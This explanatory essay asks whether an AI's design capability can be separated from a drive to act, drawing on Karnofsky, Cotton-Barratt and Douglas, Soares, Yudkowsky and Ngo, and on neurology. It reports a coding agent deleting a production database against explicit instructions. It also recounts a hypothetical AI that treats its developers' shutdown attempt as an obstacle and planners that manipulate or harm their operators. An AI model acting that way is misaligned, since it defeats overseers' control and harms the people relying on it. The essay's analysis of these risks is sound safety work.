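# Can an AI's ability to design be separated from a drive to act in the world?

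## What it means to separate designing from acting

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce designs, such as a drawing of a machine part, a computer program or a plan for an experiment. Some also act on them, by running the program or buying the parts. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether a system could be excellent at design yet have no tendency to act in the world.

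A company might give an AI a written specification for a cooling pump that must lift 40 litres of water a minute to a height of three metres, draw less than 60 watts and fit inside an existing cabinet. The AI could return only drawings, a parts list and the calculations behind them. It could also produce the same drawings and then order the parts, test a prototype and, if a supplier refuses to sell it the motor, look for a way round the refusal.

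The main argument that people could lose control of AI concerns systems that pursue goals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), for instance, deals with systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand what would happen if they gained computing power or resisted shutdown. If an AI can be highly skilled at design without pursuing goals, people could have its designs and avoid much of that danger. Otherwise, every improvement in the designs brings the danger closer.

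### Six terms, applied to the pump

*Design capability* is the ability to describe an object, program or plan that would meet a stated specification if someone built it or carried it out. An engineer can check an AI's drawings of a pump by calculation, or by building the pump and measuring its flow. Either check tests the AI's design capability, even if the AI had no part in the building. A schedule for buying the pump's motor, with a fallback for every supplier who might refuse, is also a design in this sense, and a system can write one without sending any orders.

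A system's *drive to act* is its tendency to start or continue actions that change the world towards some outcome, without anyone dictating each step. Two systems may produce equally good drawings of a pump, but one may stop there while the other starts writing to motor suppliers. A third system might design badly but have a strong drive to act, and buy all the parts for a pump too weak to lift the water.

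*Affordances* are the actions open to a system, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. A tendency to write to suppliers has no effect in a system without an email account, but the company can add one in an afternoon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an external service can carry out an operation that a model could otherwise only describe, and the model's parameters don't change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the AI *model* from the AI *system*. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other components. The report uses *scaffolding* to mean the added software that lets a model plan ahead, use tools and interact with the world.

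*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a case that shows how much affordances matter. A coding system wiped an entire production database although its instructions explicitly ruled out any changes. Without access to the live database, the system could have suggested the same command but not run it.

Changing an AI's affordances, though, can also change how it behaves. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a language model that refuses a harmful request as a chatbot is often more likely to comply when it runs as an agent. The company that gives its pump designer an email account should therefore not assume that it will behave as it did in the chat window. The six terms are independent in meaning, but only evidence can settle whether the properties vary together in real systems.

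*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which steering towards a particular outcome explains a system's behaviour. We can test for it by changing the circumstances. Suppose a system is designing a pump, and it redesigns the pump around another motor when the first goes out of stock, then finds a flatter housing when the cabinet shrinks. We can now predict its behaviour better by assuming that it will end up with a pump that meets the specification than by listing its habits. By contrast, a system that sends off a purchase order after every drawing, whether or not the parts fit together, has a strong drive to act but little goal-directedness. A program that searches ten thousand impeller shapes for the most efficient one is strongly goal-directed but has little drive to act, because the result it steers towards is only a number on a page. Much of the disagreement is about whether this kind of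 steering would stay limited to results on a page as the problems get harder. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares uses "wanting" in a related, behaviourist sense, to mean reliably causing an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside the system.

The last two terms describe how a system might respond when the supplier refuses. *Task-bound persistence* means working past obstacles to finish an assigned task, and stopping when the task is finished or someone withdraws it. A system with this property tries other suppliers, then a different motor, but stops if the company cancels the pump, even with an order half written. A *standing goal* is one that a system carries from one task to another and would pursue unasked. If the company next asks for a bicycle rack, a system with a standing goal might use that job to build up the trade credit it lacked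 when it was buying the motor. Either property could lead a system to call a second supplier, so an observer would have to see whether it stops when the pump is cancelled and whether it pursues the same goal during the next task.

A standing goal can exist in a system with hardly any affordances. An AI that only returns drawings might put an unnecessary remote connection into every controller it designs, and taking away its email account would not prevent that. A developer can also want a persistent worker without wanting it to have such goals. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains how the company sets rules for its models' behaviour, describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal and not one that its models should pursue autonomously. The models are to follow a chain of command made up of the company's rules and the instructions of developers and users. A model that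 fitted this description could still be very persistent in designing a pump.

### Karnofsky's tool and agent

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, a charity evaluator where he was co-executive director, would not recommend the Singularity Institute, which worked on how to make a future superintelligent AI "friendly". One of his objections was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. He offered Google Maps as a counterexample. It scores many possible routes on such things as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky observed that Google Maps plans routes far better than a person does, yet has no reason to trick anyone into taking one.

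He then described the difference using two short programs with the same first step. Both use existing data to calculate which action, A, would maximise some parameter, P. A *tool* then summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions also score well. An *agent* then executes A. For the pump, A might be a particular pairing of motor and impeller and P its efficiency, and both programs would choose the pairing in the same way.

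Karnofsky stressed that his tool differs from an AI "trapped in a box". A boxed AI, in the terms above, has a standing goal and very few affordances, and its keepers hope the box will contain it. His tool has no standing goal for a box to frustrate. Some people had told him that a system must collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is already a way of acting. He replied that a tool uses whatever D it is given and can report which further data would help and why. The pump designer would write that a bench test at low flow would settle the choice between two impellers, and the company would decide whether to run the test.

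*Tool AI* still means roughly what Karnofsky meant by it, which is AI that computes and displays options and leaves the choice and the action to people. The meaning of "agent" has broadened. An *AI agent* is now AI that chooses and carries out a series of actions, using what it observes after each one to choose the next. For example, it orders the motor, reads the refusal, and decides what to do next.

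Karnofsky's argument that the last step is open to choice applies to any AI where programmers can separate the calculation as a distinct step, which he thought was true of most or all software of the time. He found it intuitive that intelligence in general works this way, with options listed and scored before anything happens, but he was not highly confident. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had earlier held, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes and *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think: what to learn, and how to pick one answer out of all possible ones. If he was right, the calculation is still goal-directed when the last step is changed from "execute" to "display". His later answer to Karnofsky, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, renamed the proposal a "planning Oracle", which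 emphasizes the planning rather than the display.

### Agency in four parts

Karnofsky divided the agent into two parts, while *Decomposing Agency* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024) divides it into four, using the example of somebody making tea. *Goals* are what the agent is trying to achieve (a cup of tea). *Implementation capacity* is the ability to act in the world (hands and legs). *Situational awareness* is understanding of the world that bears on the goal (where the kettle is). *Planning capacity* is the ability to choose actions that serve the goal, given the situation and the actions available (go downstairs, put the kettle on). A person has all four in one body, probably entangled, and Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suspect that this makes people too quick to assume that an AI would also have all four together.

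Goals, situational awareness, planning and implementation often come from different people or institutions. A coach or therapist supplies planning, while the client supplies the rest. A doctor who runs tests and prescribes treatment for the patient to follow at home supplies both situational awareness and planning. An employee who builds a website to a brief supplies implementation and some local planning, while the employer supplies the reasons for wanting the website. When a patient is in a coma, the doctor supplies nearly everything except the goals, which are the patient's wishes.

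The work on the pump is divided in much the same way. The company has the goal and the workshop, and the AI has the planning capacity. Each has part of the situational awareness, since the AI may have data on every motor on the market but no information about the damp in the cabinet. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas describe planning capacity as a function that takes a description of a choice and a goal, and returns a description of an action that would be reasonably effective. This is very close to design capability as defined above. The goal is an input, just as the 60-watt limit is, and a function of this form need not retain it after returning an answer.

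Cotton-Barratt and Douglas leave open whether anyone can build a powerful function of this kind. Planning without ulterior motives seems entirely possible to them in the abstract, since people can work out how a burglar would enter their house without wanting to burgle it. But they allow that strong, general planning capacity might be difficult to build without accidentally including some goal-directed element. About a year later, one of them commented that the essay asked many more questions than it answered, and that he had not got much further with them since. The division is best used as a vocabulary. It shows that a planner without goals is a coherent thing to ask for, but not how hard one would be to build.

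### How developers make these systems

Karnofsky's two steps and the four-part division both describe a system made of separable parts. Programmers built route planners that way, but developers make current AI differently.

A *language model* is a neural network that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. The network consists of layers of simple calculating units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. The model produces whole answers, such as essays, programs or parts lists, by adding one small piece of text at a time.

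*Pretraining* is the first and most expensive stage of training. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad information about the world, including pumps. But people with aims of their own wrote much of the training text, and a model that predicts such text well can also write as someone with aims would. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern writes that he had considered the idea that dangerous drives might arise inside a tool's own planning mostly theoretical. He took it more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, could imitate agents just by predicting text.

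*Reinforcement learning* usually follows. The model produces outputs, a scoring process rewards the desirable ones and penalises the others, and training adjusts the weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more common. The reward may come from human judgement, as when engineers compare two pump drawings and mark the better one. In mathematics and programming it often comes from an automatic check, and a simulation of the water flow could check the pump design in the same way. A developer could also withhold the reward until a working pump has been built. Training would then strengthen whatever steps came before the success, which might include the ones that got round the supplier.

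Nobody in this process writes one block of code that calculates and another that executes. Developers still control the scaffolding, so they can decide whether the model's output goes to a screen or to an ordering system. To that extent, they still have Karnofsky's choice of a last step. But his condition was that programmers could separate the calculation itself, and nobody can establish that about a trained network by reading its source code. Developers can specify limits on a model's affordances, but they would have to find out whether it lacks a drive to act.

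### Three claims that people confuse

Somebody who says that design "can be separated" from action may have any of three claims in mind.

The most modest claim is that *separation is possible in principle*, meaning that at least one possible program designs superb pumps, and much harder things, with no drive to act. A single working example at the right level of ability would prove it. Google Maps is an example at a low level, but people disagree about what it implies for problems where nobody can list the options in advance. Yudkowsky's remark about needing goals in order to think is an argument against this claim.

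A bolder claim is that current training methods can produce a program that designs without a strong drive to act. Such a program may exist even if pretraining and reinforcement learning tend not to find it. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's worry about goals getting in by accident bears on this claim. Experiments on trained models do too, but they test only the methods somebody has tried. If all of those methods produced systems with a strong drive to act, separation could still be possible in principle.

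Another claim is that *separation would last in use*. Suppose the company has its ideal pump designer, and an employee spends each morning copying part numbers from its drawings into order forms. Eventually somebody will ask for a version that fills in the forms. Readers of Karnofsky's objection raised this point at once, and Gwern devotes half of an essay to it. He argues that tools are under constant economic pressure to become agents, because users want tasks done and not just instructions for doing them, and because having a person approve each step slows everything down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is more guarded but gives a similar warning that operators may expand a system's role, so the restrictions at the start of a deployment are incomplete evidence about the limits that will hold later. Giving a system new ways to act might not by itself change its drive to act, but further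 training on completed orders might.

Gwern's essay also shows how easily these claims get mixed together. Alongside its commercial argument, it argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, since a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns more from them. This second argument is about how far design capability can go without action, and it could be wrong even if the commercial argument were right. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents anyway to outrun their rivals. He replied that this called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That reply doesn't weaken his claims that a tool is possible and safe, but whether it would stay a tool then depends on whoever has to enforce the measures.

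## Why human engineers design without acting

Google Maps solves an easy kind of problem, so it is weak evidence about a machine that could design a rocket. Human engineers look like a better example. A structural engineer may spend two years on a bridge, working out the loads, the foundations and the order in which the steel should go up, and then hand over the drawings and start on something else. Clients never build many of the things engineers design, and the engineers rarely respond by building them themselves. If someone can be so capable at design without a drive to build, the argument runs, then the capability doesn't produce the drive, and an AI could have the capability without the drive.

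An engineer who designs a bridge but doesn't build it still acts in other ways. She phones the steel supplier, argues with the planning office, applies for better jobs and saves for a house. She has plenty of drive to act, but it doesn't lead her to build her own bridges. The implications for AI depend on why she stops at the drawings. She may have no wish to see the bridge built, she may be driven to do other things, or she may want the bridge very much but be held back by something. An AI that simply lacked the wish would stop where she does. If other interests or outside restraints stop her, an AI would stop only if it had similar ones.

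### Six reasons to stop at the drawings

The most obvious reason is the division of labour, since a contractor will build the bridge better than the engineer would. Even an engineer who badly wants the bridge built can help most by producing good drawings and passing them on. Leaving construction to others therefore doesn't show that she lacks a drive to act, because she may be satisfying it through them. Her conduct during construction is better evidence, and many engineers visit the site, answer the builders' questions and press for corrections when the work departs from the plans. An AI would share this reason to delegate only as long as people did the rest of the work better or more cheaply. A person specialises because skills such as welding take years to learn and she can do only one job at a time. An AI that can already fill in an order form for parts faster than an employee has less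 reason to leave that job to him.

An engineer's drive may be for pay rather than for getting her design built. A salaried engineer usually earns the same whether or not the client builds, so she has what she came for once the drawings are finished. An engineer who owns part of a firm that both designs and builds, however, has a reason to pursue the building work too. An AI doesn't need an income. Its closest equivalent to a salary is the reward used in training, which developers could give for drawings alone. But the comparison is loose, because the engineer already wanted money when she took the job, whereas reward changes a network's weights, and its developers then have to find out what tendencies they have produced.

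*Licensing and liability* discourage engineers from building what they design. California's Professional Engineers Act requires a licence to practise civil engineering. It defines an engineer's supervision of construction as periodic observation of materials and completed work to see whether they generally comply with the plans, and excludes responsibility for running the construction process, its equipment and its workers. Contractors need a separate licence under another chapter of the state's Business and Professions Code, which exempts engineers only while they act solely in their professional capacity. An engineer who built a client's bridge herself would generally need that second licence, and she could be sued if the bridge failed.

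Rules against building without permission would have little point if nobody were inclined to do it. They work by threatening people with the loss of a licence, money or liberty, and an AI has none of these. The threat does reach the company that runs the AI, which may then restrict the AI's affordances (what it is able to do) without deterring the AI itself. For a threat to deter the AI directly, the AI would have to care about keeping something from one job to the next. That would give it a standing goal, which a designer without a drive is supposed to lack.

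When *lack of money and machines* stops engineers from building, we learn almost nothing about their drive to act. A rocket engineer with no launch pad behaves the same way whether or not she wants to reach Mars. We would learn more from what engineers do when they get money, and some of them found companies to build what they had only drawn. An AI is less likely to share this reason than any of the others, because whoever runs it can give it a budget and access to suppliers.

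Engineers also have *other things they would rather do* with their limited hours, such as designing the next bridge, coaching a football team or sleeping. An AI doesn't need to sleep, and its operators can run many copies of it at once, so competing interests would not limit its time in the same way. It also would not be very reassuring if an AI left the building work alone because it preferred to pursue something else, since it would then have a standing goal that we might learn nothing about from its drawings.

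*Professional norms* are harder to classify. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, requires engineers to act as faithful agents or trustees for each employer or client, and to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. A young engineer may feel such a norm as a restraint. After twenty years, it may no longer restrain her because it has become part of what she wants. The code also requires an engineer to notify her employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules her judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property. The profession therefore expects engineers to stay interested in their designs after handing over the drawings.

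Developers can write comparable norms for an AI, and OpenAI's chain of command is an attempt to do so. Researchers would need to test whether training instils them as firmly as a career does. The technology investor Jaan Tallinn has suggested that people like others to follow rules, even at some loss of competence, because rule-followers are easier to reason about. If he is right, professional norms developed among people who had drives of their own and needed to trust one another.

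None of the six reasons is a clear example of an engineer lacking a drive to act. Some engineers surely are indifferent to whether a particular bridge goes up, which shows that skill at designing an object doesn't by itself create a desire for that object. But the indifferent engineer has other desires, and some of them motivated her to finish two years of calculations.

### Planning for somebody else's goal

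People can also make plans for goals they don't hold. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas give the example of a homeowner who works out how a burglar would get in. Professional advisers make such plans for a living, and people in their professions consider it a mark of excellence to set their own aims aside.

This is better evidence for separation than the engineer's habit of stopping at the drawings, because it concerns the planning itself. The homeowner can plan a burglary well even though she has only imagined the goal. But she imagines the burglar because she wants to keep him out. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas observe that when people prepare against an adversary, their own goals require them to set their values aside. Her goals determined when she began the exercise, how much effort to put into it and what to do with the answer. The example shows that a planner's own goal can differ from the goal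 it plans for, but not that a planner can have no goal of its own.

People are also not always good at setting their goals aside. A financial adviser on commission may recommend whichever of two equally sound investments pays him more, and the client could check every figure without noticing. Rules about conflicts of interest exist because of such *ulterior motives*. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas add that developers might give an AI planner ulterior motives on purpose, as well as by accident. They worry much less about fixed limits on the advice. A friend who would never suggest breaking the law also gives slanted advice, but such a limit is unlikely to become an active pursuit of power.

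### How much a human example can show

Yudkowsky gave a general reply to arguments from human cases in a comment on the published transcript of his 2021 discussion with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. He wrote that people often tell him that some human of a particular intelligence, in a particular complicated situation, once did a certain kind of work without the dangerous result he predicts. He answers that one then has to look at that human and that situation to see why the ability took such a narrow form, and that a more general system will not reproduce those details when the dice are rolled again.

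The reply that human restraint depends on special circumstances fits engineers fairly well. They stop at the drawings mostly because of salaries, contractors' licences and limited time, and an AI designer might have none of these constraints. But the reply is only a reason to look for special circumstances, and it can't establish in advance that every human case depends on them. It also applies equally to human ambition, since if engineers' restraint has causes peculiar to people, the human pursuit of power may too.

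In a September 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky accepted that human minds have many oddities, but warned against hoping for the same ones in AI. He also thought these oddities start to diminish near the top of the range of human ability. His example was the mathematician John von Neumann, who was fairly reflective and helped to generalise the theory of utility functions, which assign numbers to outcomes according to how strongly an agent prefers them. Yudkowsky argued that von Neumann's achievements were not those of "some very specialized hypernerd" who devoted all his intelligence to mathematics, science and engineering and never developed opinions about politics. If von Neumann is typical, we should expect fewer pure specialists as ability rises, and an extremely able AI designer would be unlikely to care only about its designs.

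A reader of the transcript who had looked into von Neumann's life doubted that he weighed his choices by a utility function. Von Neumann was terrified of dying at the end of his life, yet he had overeaten for years and driven so recklessly that he supposedly wrecked a car about once a year. Another reader answered that overeating might be a reasonable trade for someone who cared more about his scientific work than about a long life, and that changing a habit takes attention he could spend on mathematics. The first reader agreed that the examples were not conclusive, and the second agreed that truly dangerous driving would suggest von Neumann was not trying very seriously to achieve an ambitious long-term goal.

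Von Neumann's driving counts against the idea that great ability brings a consistent pursuit of goals, but it doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's observation that he had broad interests. That observation is about one man, though, and doesn't show whether he needed his political opinions to do his mathematics. Ngo replied that if minds at roughly the human level have so many oddities, then the lopsided AI systems he had in mind are less unlikely than Yudkowsky's theory implied.

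### What humans evolved to do

Ngo thinks human ambition owes much to human history. Genes carry little information, so children do not inherit what their parents know about the world, and each has to work it out again. Ngo argued that if genes had passed on more of this knowledge, individual people would have been much less capable of new tasks. He called this limit a *genomic bottleneck* and saw it as one reason humans are more "agentic" than they would otherwise have been. Yudkowsky said this seemed indisputable. He also agreed with Ngo that humans developed in places where they had to spend their days surviving, not solving mathematics problems.

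One reader disputed the bottleneck, arguing that most of the human genome is junk, so its size can't be a tight constraint, and that evolution would have used the spare room if passing on more knowledge had been worthwhile. Ngo answered that he meant several obstacles together. It is hard to get knowledge from a parent's brain into the genes and then from the genes into a child's brain, and a large genome is a burden to maintain. He granted that he would be wrong if the real explanation were that inherited knowledge is of little use, but he thought this unlikely.

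Ngo concluded from these differences that humans seem to want to take over the world mainly because doing so is very similar to things they evolved to do, such as taking over their tribe. If so, he thought, we could fairly safely ask questions of an intelligence without that history, even one noticeably above human level. He also pointed out that evolution had done very little to adapt the human brain for science, and inferred that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

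Yudkowsky agreed up to this point, but he rejected the claim that people want power *only* because it resembles things they evolved to do. Ngo at once accepted that there were other reasons. Yudkowsky remarked that removing five reasons why something would go wrong doesn't help much if two remain that are much harder to remove. He broadly accepted Ngo's statement about the scientist and the conqueror, but added that anyone who didn't understand what the two have in common would overestimate how far the science could go without the conquest.

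In a later exchange, Tallinn suggested that differences between men and women might be evidence about where the urge for power comes from. Yudkowsky replied that men may try to take over the world for unintelligent reasons, but that men and women who are smart enough follow the same reasoning. On this view, ambition has two sources, an inherited appetite and a deliberate inference that power would be useful. Ngo's account of human evolution explains the appetite. An AI with no ancestors could still make the inference, but only if it had some goal for which power would be useful. The more important question is therefore whether a system can become very good at solving hard problems without acquiring such a goal, and the history of human evolution can't settle that.

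Yudkowsky also argued from evolution that training an AI hard on one task could bring along abilities that nobody had asked for. Natural selection favoured people who chipped better flint handaxes and schemed better against their rivals. The same genes later made nuclear engineers possible, although none of our ancestors had more children because they could build nuclear power plants. This is a good reason to expect that a system trained to design would also be able to scheme, but a weaker reason to expect that it would be inclined to. The handaxe example shows abilities spreading from one task to another, while Ngo's claim was about where the motives come from.

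### Patients who start almost nothing unprompted

Brain damage sometimes removes most of an adult's drive but leaves many other abilities intact. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three such patients, who had recovered from brain disease caused by poisoning. They had normal intellectual capacities and little or no trouble with movement. They did almost nothing of their own accord, though they became active when another person prompted them. Scans showed damage on both sides of the brain in the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep below the cortex.

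Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues later reported eight patients with damage in the same region who had also lost their drive but kept their intellectual function. In *Auto-Activation Deficit*, Laplane and Dubois (2001) gave the condition that name and described it as a failure to activate mental processes spontaneously. It affects thought and feeling as well as behaviour. Patients typically feel that their mind is empty when nobody is stimulating them.

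These patients come much closer than the engineers to having ability without drive. A patient with auto-activation deficit may stay quietly in one place all day, while an engineer who goes home at five still has plans for the evening. The condition also suggests that the human brain has partly separate machinery for motivation. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, a review that uses another name for the syndrome, proposes that one part of the basal ganglia serves motivation in people, as researchers suspect it does in animals.

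Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, report detailed test scores for one patient, a 26-year-old kitchen aide. A heroin overdose had stopped his circulation, and he was in a coma for 15 days. After waking, he neither spoke nor began any activity unless somebody stimulated him. The team tested him 4, 15 and 36 months after the injury, but he completed only part of the first set of tests because he lacked initiative.

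| Test | Typical score | 15 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with visual patterns (Raven's matrices) | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence scale | 100 | 79 | 84 |
| Words recalled after a delay, without help | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Words recalled after a delay, counting those recalled with cues | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Correct card sorts that he found himself | 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Card sorts after explicit cues | 23 | 24 | 24 |

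At 15 months the man reasoned about visual patterns as well as the average person. He did badly when he had to produce words or sorting rules himself, but performed at or near the typical level once the examiner gave him cues. Between 15 and 36 months, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 per cent, and he chose films to watch and went shopping regularly. Yet his unaided recall did not improve, and he still needed other people's control to plan and perform complex actions. Riveros and colleagues conclude that he had two separate problems, a loss of drive and a *dysexecutive syndrome*, which means trouble with tasks like planning and switching between rules. This complicates any comparison of him to a designer who can carry out any step that someone else suggests but can't think of the next one.

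So he is not an example of intact planning without drive. Riveros and colleagues mention a closer example, a patient with damage low in the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia, who had a disorder of behaviour but no dysexecutive syndrome. Another patient, with damage higher in the same structure, had the dysexecutive syndrome but kept his power of self-activation. Together, the two cases rule out the possibility that one ability is simply more fragile than the other. But the team found very few reports of patients with one problem and not the other, and the two often occur together. Loss of drive is also not the usual result of injury to this region. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, a review of published cases, reports abulia, a marked loss of initiative, in 28 per cent of patients with damage to the caudate nucleus and in 10 per cent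 of those with damage to the lentiform nuclei, where the patients of Laplane and colleagues had their lesions.

The patients who lost their drive still did some things unprompted. Two of the three in the 1984 paper had repetitive behaviours that resembled compulsions, and the kitchen aide counted and checked things. Removing one source of unprompted action from an AI might likewise leave others in place.

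Comparing these patients with a designer is also difficult because a test question takes a few minutes and an examiner asks each one, whereas designing a bridge takes months and the engineer has to come up with most of the questions. Neurologists disagree about how completely prompting restores such patients. Laplane and Dubois wrote that external stimulation can totally reverse the deficit, while *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, a study of patients with dementia, describes the reversal as partial and temporary. The related condition of *adynamia* causes particular difficulty with new or complex activities that have many steps, according to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*. People with adynamia often know what they want to do and talk about their plans, but lack the drive to begin. One short prompt might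 be enough for such a patient to do a calculation, but designing a bridge would take a very long series of prompts.

All these patients had also acquired their abilities before they lost their drive. The kitchen aide learned to read, reason and cook during the 26 years before he lost his. His case can show that an ability survives the loss of drive, but not that it could have developed without drive. There is some evidence that it would have developed less well, since *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* reports that adynamia makes it harder for patients to learn ways of coping and to apply the skills that therapists teach them. A language model, by contrast, doesn't need drive to find material to learn from during pretraining, because developers supply it.

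## The argument that solving hard problems requires pursuing a goal

A patient who has lost his drive can sort cards while an examiner prompts him, but a bridge takes years to build, and somebody has to return to the work after every setback. Nate Soares argues that machines also need this persistence for long projects. His *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) responds to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything, and who asked when the researchers who had predicted goal-seeking AI would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of the time were also poor at *long-horizon tasks*, such as a large engineering project of a new kind or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. He regards the lack of wants and the lack of ability as more or less the same fact. If he is right, developers who build models that can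 do these tasks will also be building models that want things.

### Soares's argument step by step

Soares apologises for being vague and doesn't number his premises, but his reasoning has four steps:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system can succeed reliably at such tasks only if it finds a way past each obstacle and then heads for the same target again.
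3. Hitting a target reliably, despite many obstacles, is what Soares means by wanting in the behaviourist sense.
4. Success at long tasks and wanting in the behaviourist sense therefore rise together.

A system clearly has to keep returning to its target. An AI that must deliver a working pump will rarely succeed if it switches to designing fans whenever a supplier refuses it a motor. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* starts from a similar hypothesis, that reliable work on long tasks depends on abilities such as persistence and adaptability.

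The step about wanting is a definition, which Soares illustrates with an example he credits to Yudkowsky. We wouldn't say a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals, even if we didn't know how it worked.

Soares says the conclusion seems almost tautological to him, and he treats it as a matter of degree. Because so much of it follows from a definition, we can't learn more from it than from the definition itself. A system may meet that definition whether it acquired its target during months of training or read it in an instruction a minute ago, and whether it would keep the target for an afternoon or forever.

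Soares makes a separate claim, which he says he supports with even less argument. An AI has to pursue some target robustly to do well at long tasks, but this need not be the target its developers trained it for or the one its users ask for. He compares the AI with humans, who want good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them. Among our ancestors, these wants led to many surviving descendants, so aliens watching early humans might have concluded that humans wanted descendants, but the invention of birth control showed otherwise. Soares expects an AI's real target to be a similar mix of things that happened to accompany success in training.

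He then combines the two claims in a short story. An AI leaves training and starts work on bigger problems, which require it to grow smarter and develop new tools. Its developers discover that it is pursuing neither what they trained it to pursue nor what they asked for. By then it is extremely good at noticing, understanding and removing whatever interferes with its plans, and it treats their attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

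The story depends on both the four steps and the separate claim about targets. Without that claim, the AI might be pursuing exactly what its developers asked for, which could include stopping when they tell it to.

### Hard problems as searches

In his September 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion by considering how hard a problem is rather than how long it takes. He described the problems that worry him as searches for an input x that makes S(R(x)) large. The *result function* R gives what would happen if somebody used x, and the *scoring function* S gives how good that result would be.

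For the pump, x is a set of drawings. R(x) is the flow, power use and size of the pump that a workshop would build from them, and S measures how well those figures meet the specification. A plan to take over a rival company has the same form. x is a series of offers and letters, R(x) is how the shareholders would respond, and S is the number of shares the buyer would end up with. Yudkowsky also used the example of a cat, which finds the muscle movements that end with a mouse in its mouth, wherever the mouse starts.

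Yudkowsky told Ngo that the danger comes from the strength of the search, however it is carried out. He had asked people to imagine a malfunctioning, mindless time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips later. The machine would emit an output that killed its builders if their deaths led to more paperclips, though nothing inside it resembles a desire. Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't choose plans without regard to their consequences, much as the brain's visual cortex recognises objects without pursuing a goal. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was asking for water that isn't wet, because a plan just is a path to some outcome.

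He is right that any good design is good because of its results. But the time machine's result function, R, covers everything its output causes, including what people do after reading it, while the pump designer's R covers only how a pump behaves. A drawing that fooled the chief engineer into approving it would score no better, because the chief engineer isn't part of the pump designer's R. A strong search over pumps could therefore find remarkable pumps without searching for ways to influence people.

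Ngo distinguished the part of a plan that solves the problem from the part that manipulates whoever will carry it out. He asked whether training could lead a system to spend 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulation. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would be lethal if it designed molecular machines and spent 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He also doubted that this distinction would exist inside the AI, since people draw it for their own purposes and the AI would have no reason to.

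Yudkowsky expects R to widen because of how training finds solutions. A very hard problem contains many smaller ones, and he thinks training would usually find general, overlapping patterns before it found a separate trick for each. He pointed out that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. He also said that GPT-3 had generalised further, with a simpler architecture, than even he had been arguing that AI would. On this view, an AI trained on enough hard design problems might end up with a general ability to work out what causes what, which it could also apply to people.

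### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compared this spread of ability to driving. A system trained to drive red cars very well will also be able to drive blue cars, even if it has never seen one, because the two tasks have so much in common. Yudkowsky thinks that designing molecular machines and outwitting people also have more in common than they seem to, so an AI trained hard on one would probably be able to do the other.

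If this is correct, nobody should assume that an AI that is excellent at design will be too inept to do harm. But the cars, like Yudkowsky's flint handaxes, show only that abilities carry over from one task to another. Two tasks can require the same ability even when the motives for doing them differ.

Yudkowsky himself allowed for a difference between having an ability and using it. He said developers could perhaps ask for a system that is able to drive blue cars but refuses to, though they couldn't get one that lacked the ability. He also said an AI might drive only red cars for its whole existence, but he worried that its skill would be ready for use on blue cars if something inside it ever directed it to them.

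So the red-car argument needs a further reason to expect that something will point that way. Ngo argued this further by describing a *hypothetical planner*. Like the planning function of Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, it receives a goal and returns a plan, but the situation it plans for need not be real. Ngo distinguished this system from one that tries to achieve goals in its actual situation.

Yudkowsky agreed that a planner concerned only with hypothetical situations was a coherent thing to want to build, and that it would be noticeably less dangerous, but still dangerous. He gave three reasons for concern. Training might not produce it, since a system trained on hypothetical situations could develop goals that extend beyond them. Its plans might also harm the people who read them, if a way of influencing people in the hypothetical situation also worked on real people. And somebody could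 make the planner dangerous without changing its insides by describing the real world to it as its hypothetical situation, a difference he put at one line of code.

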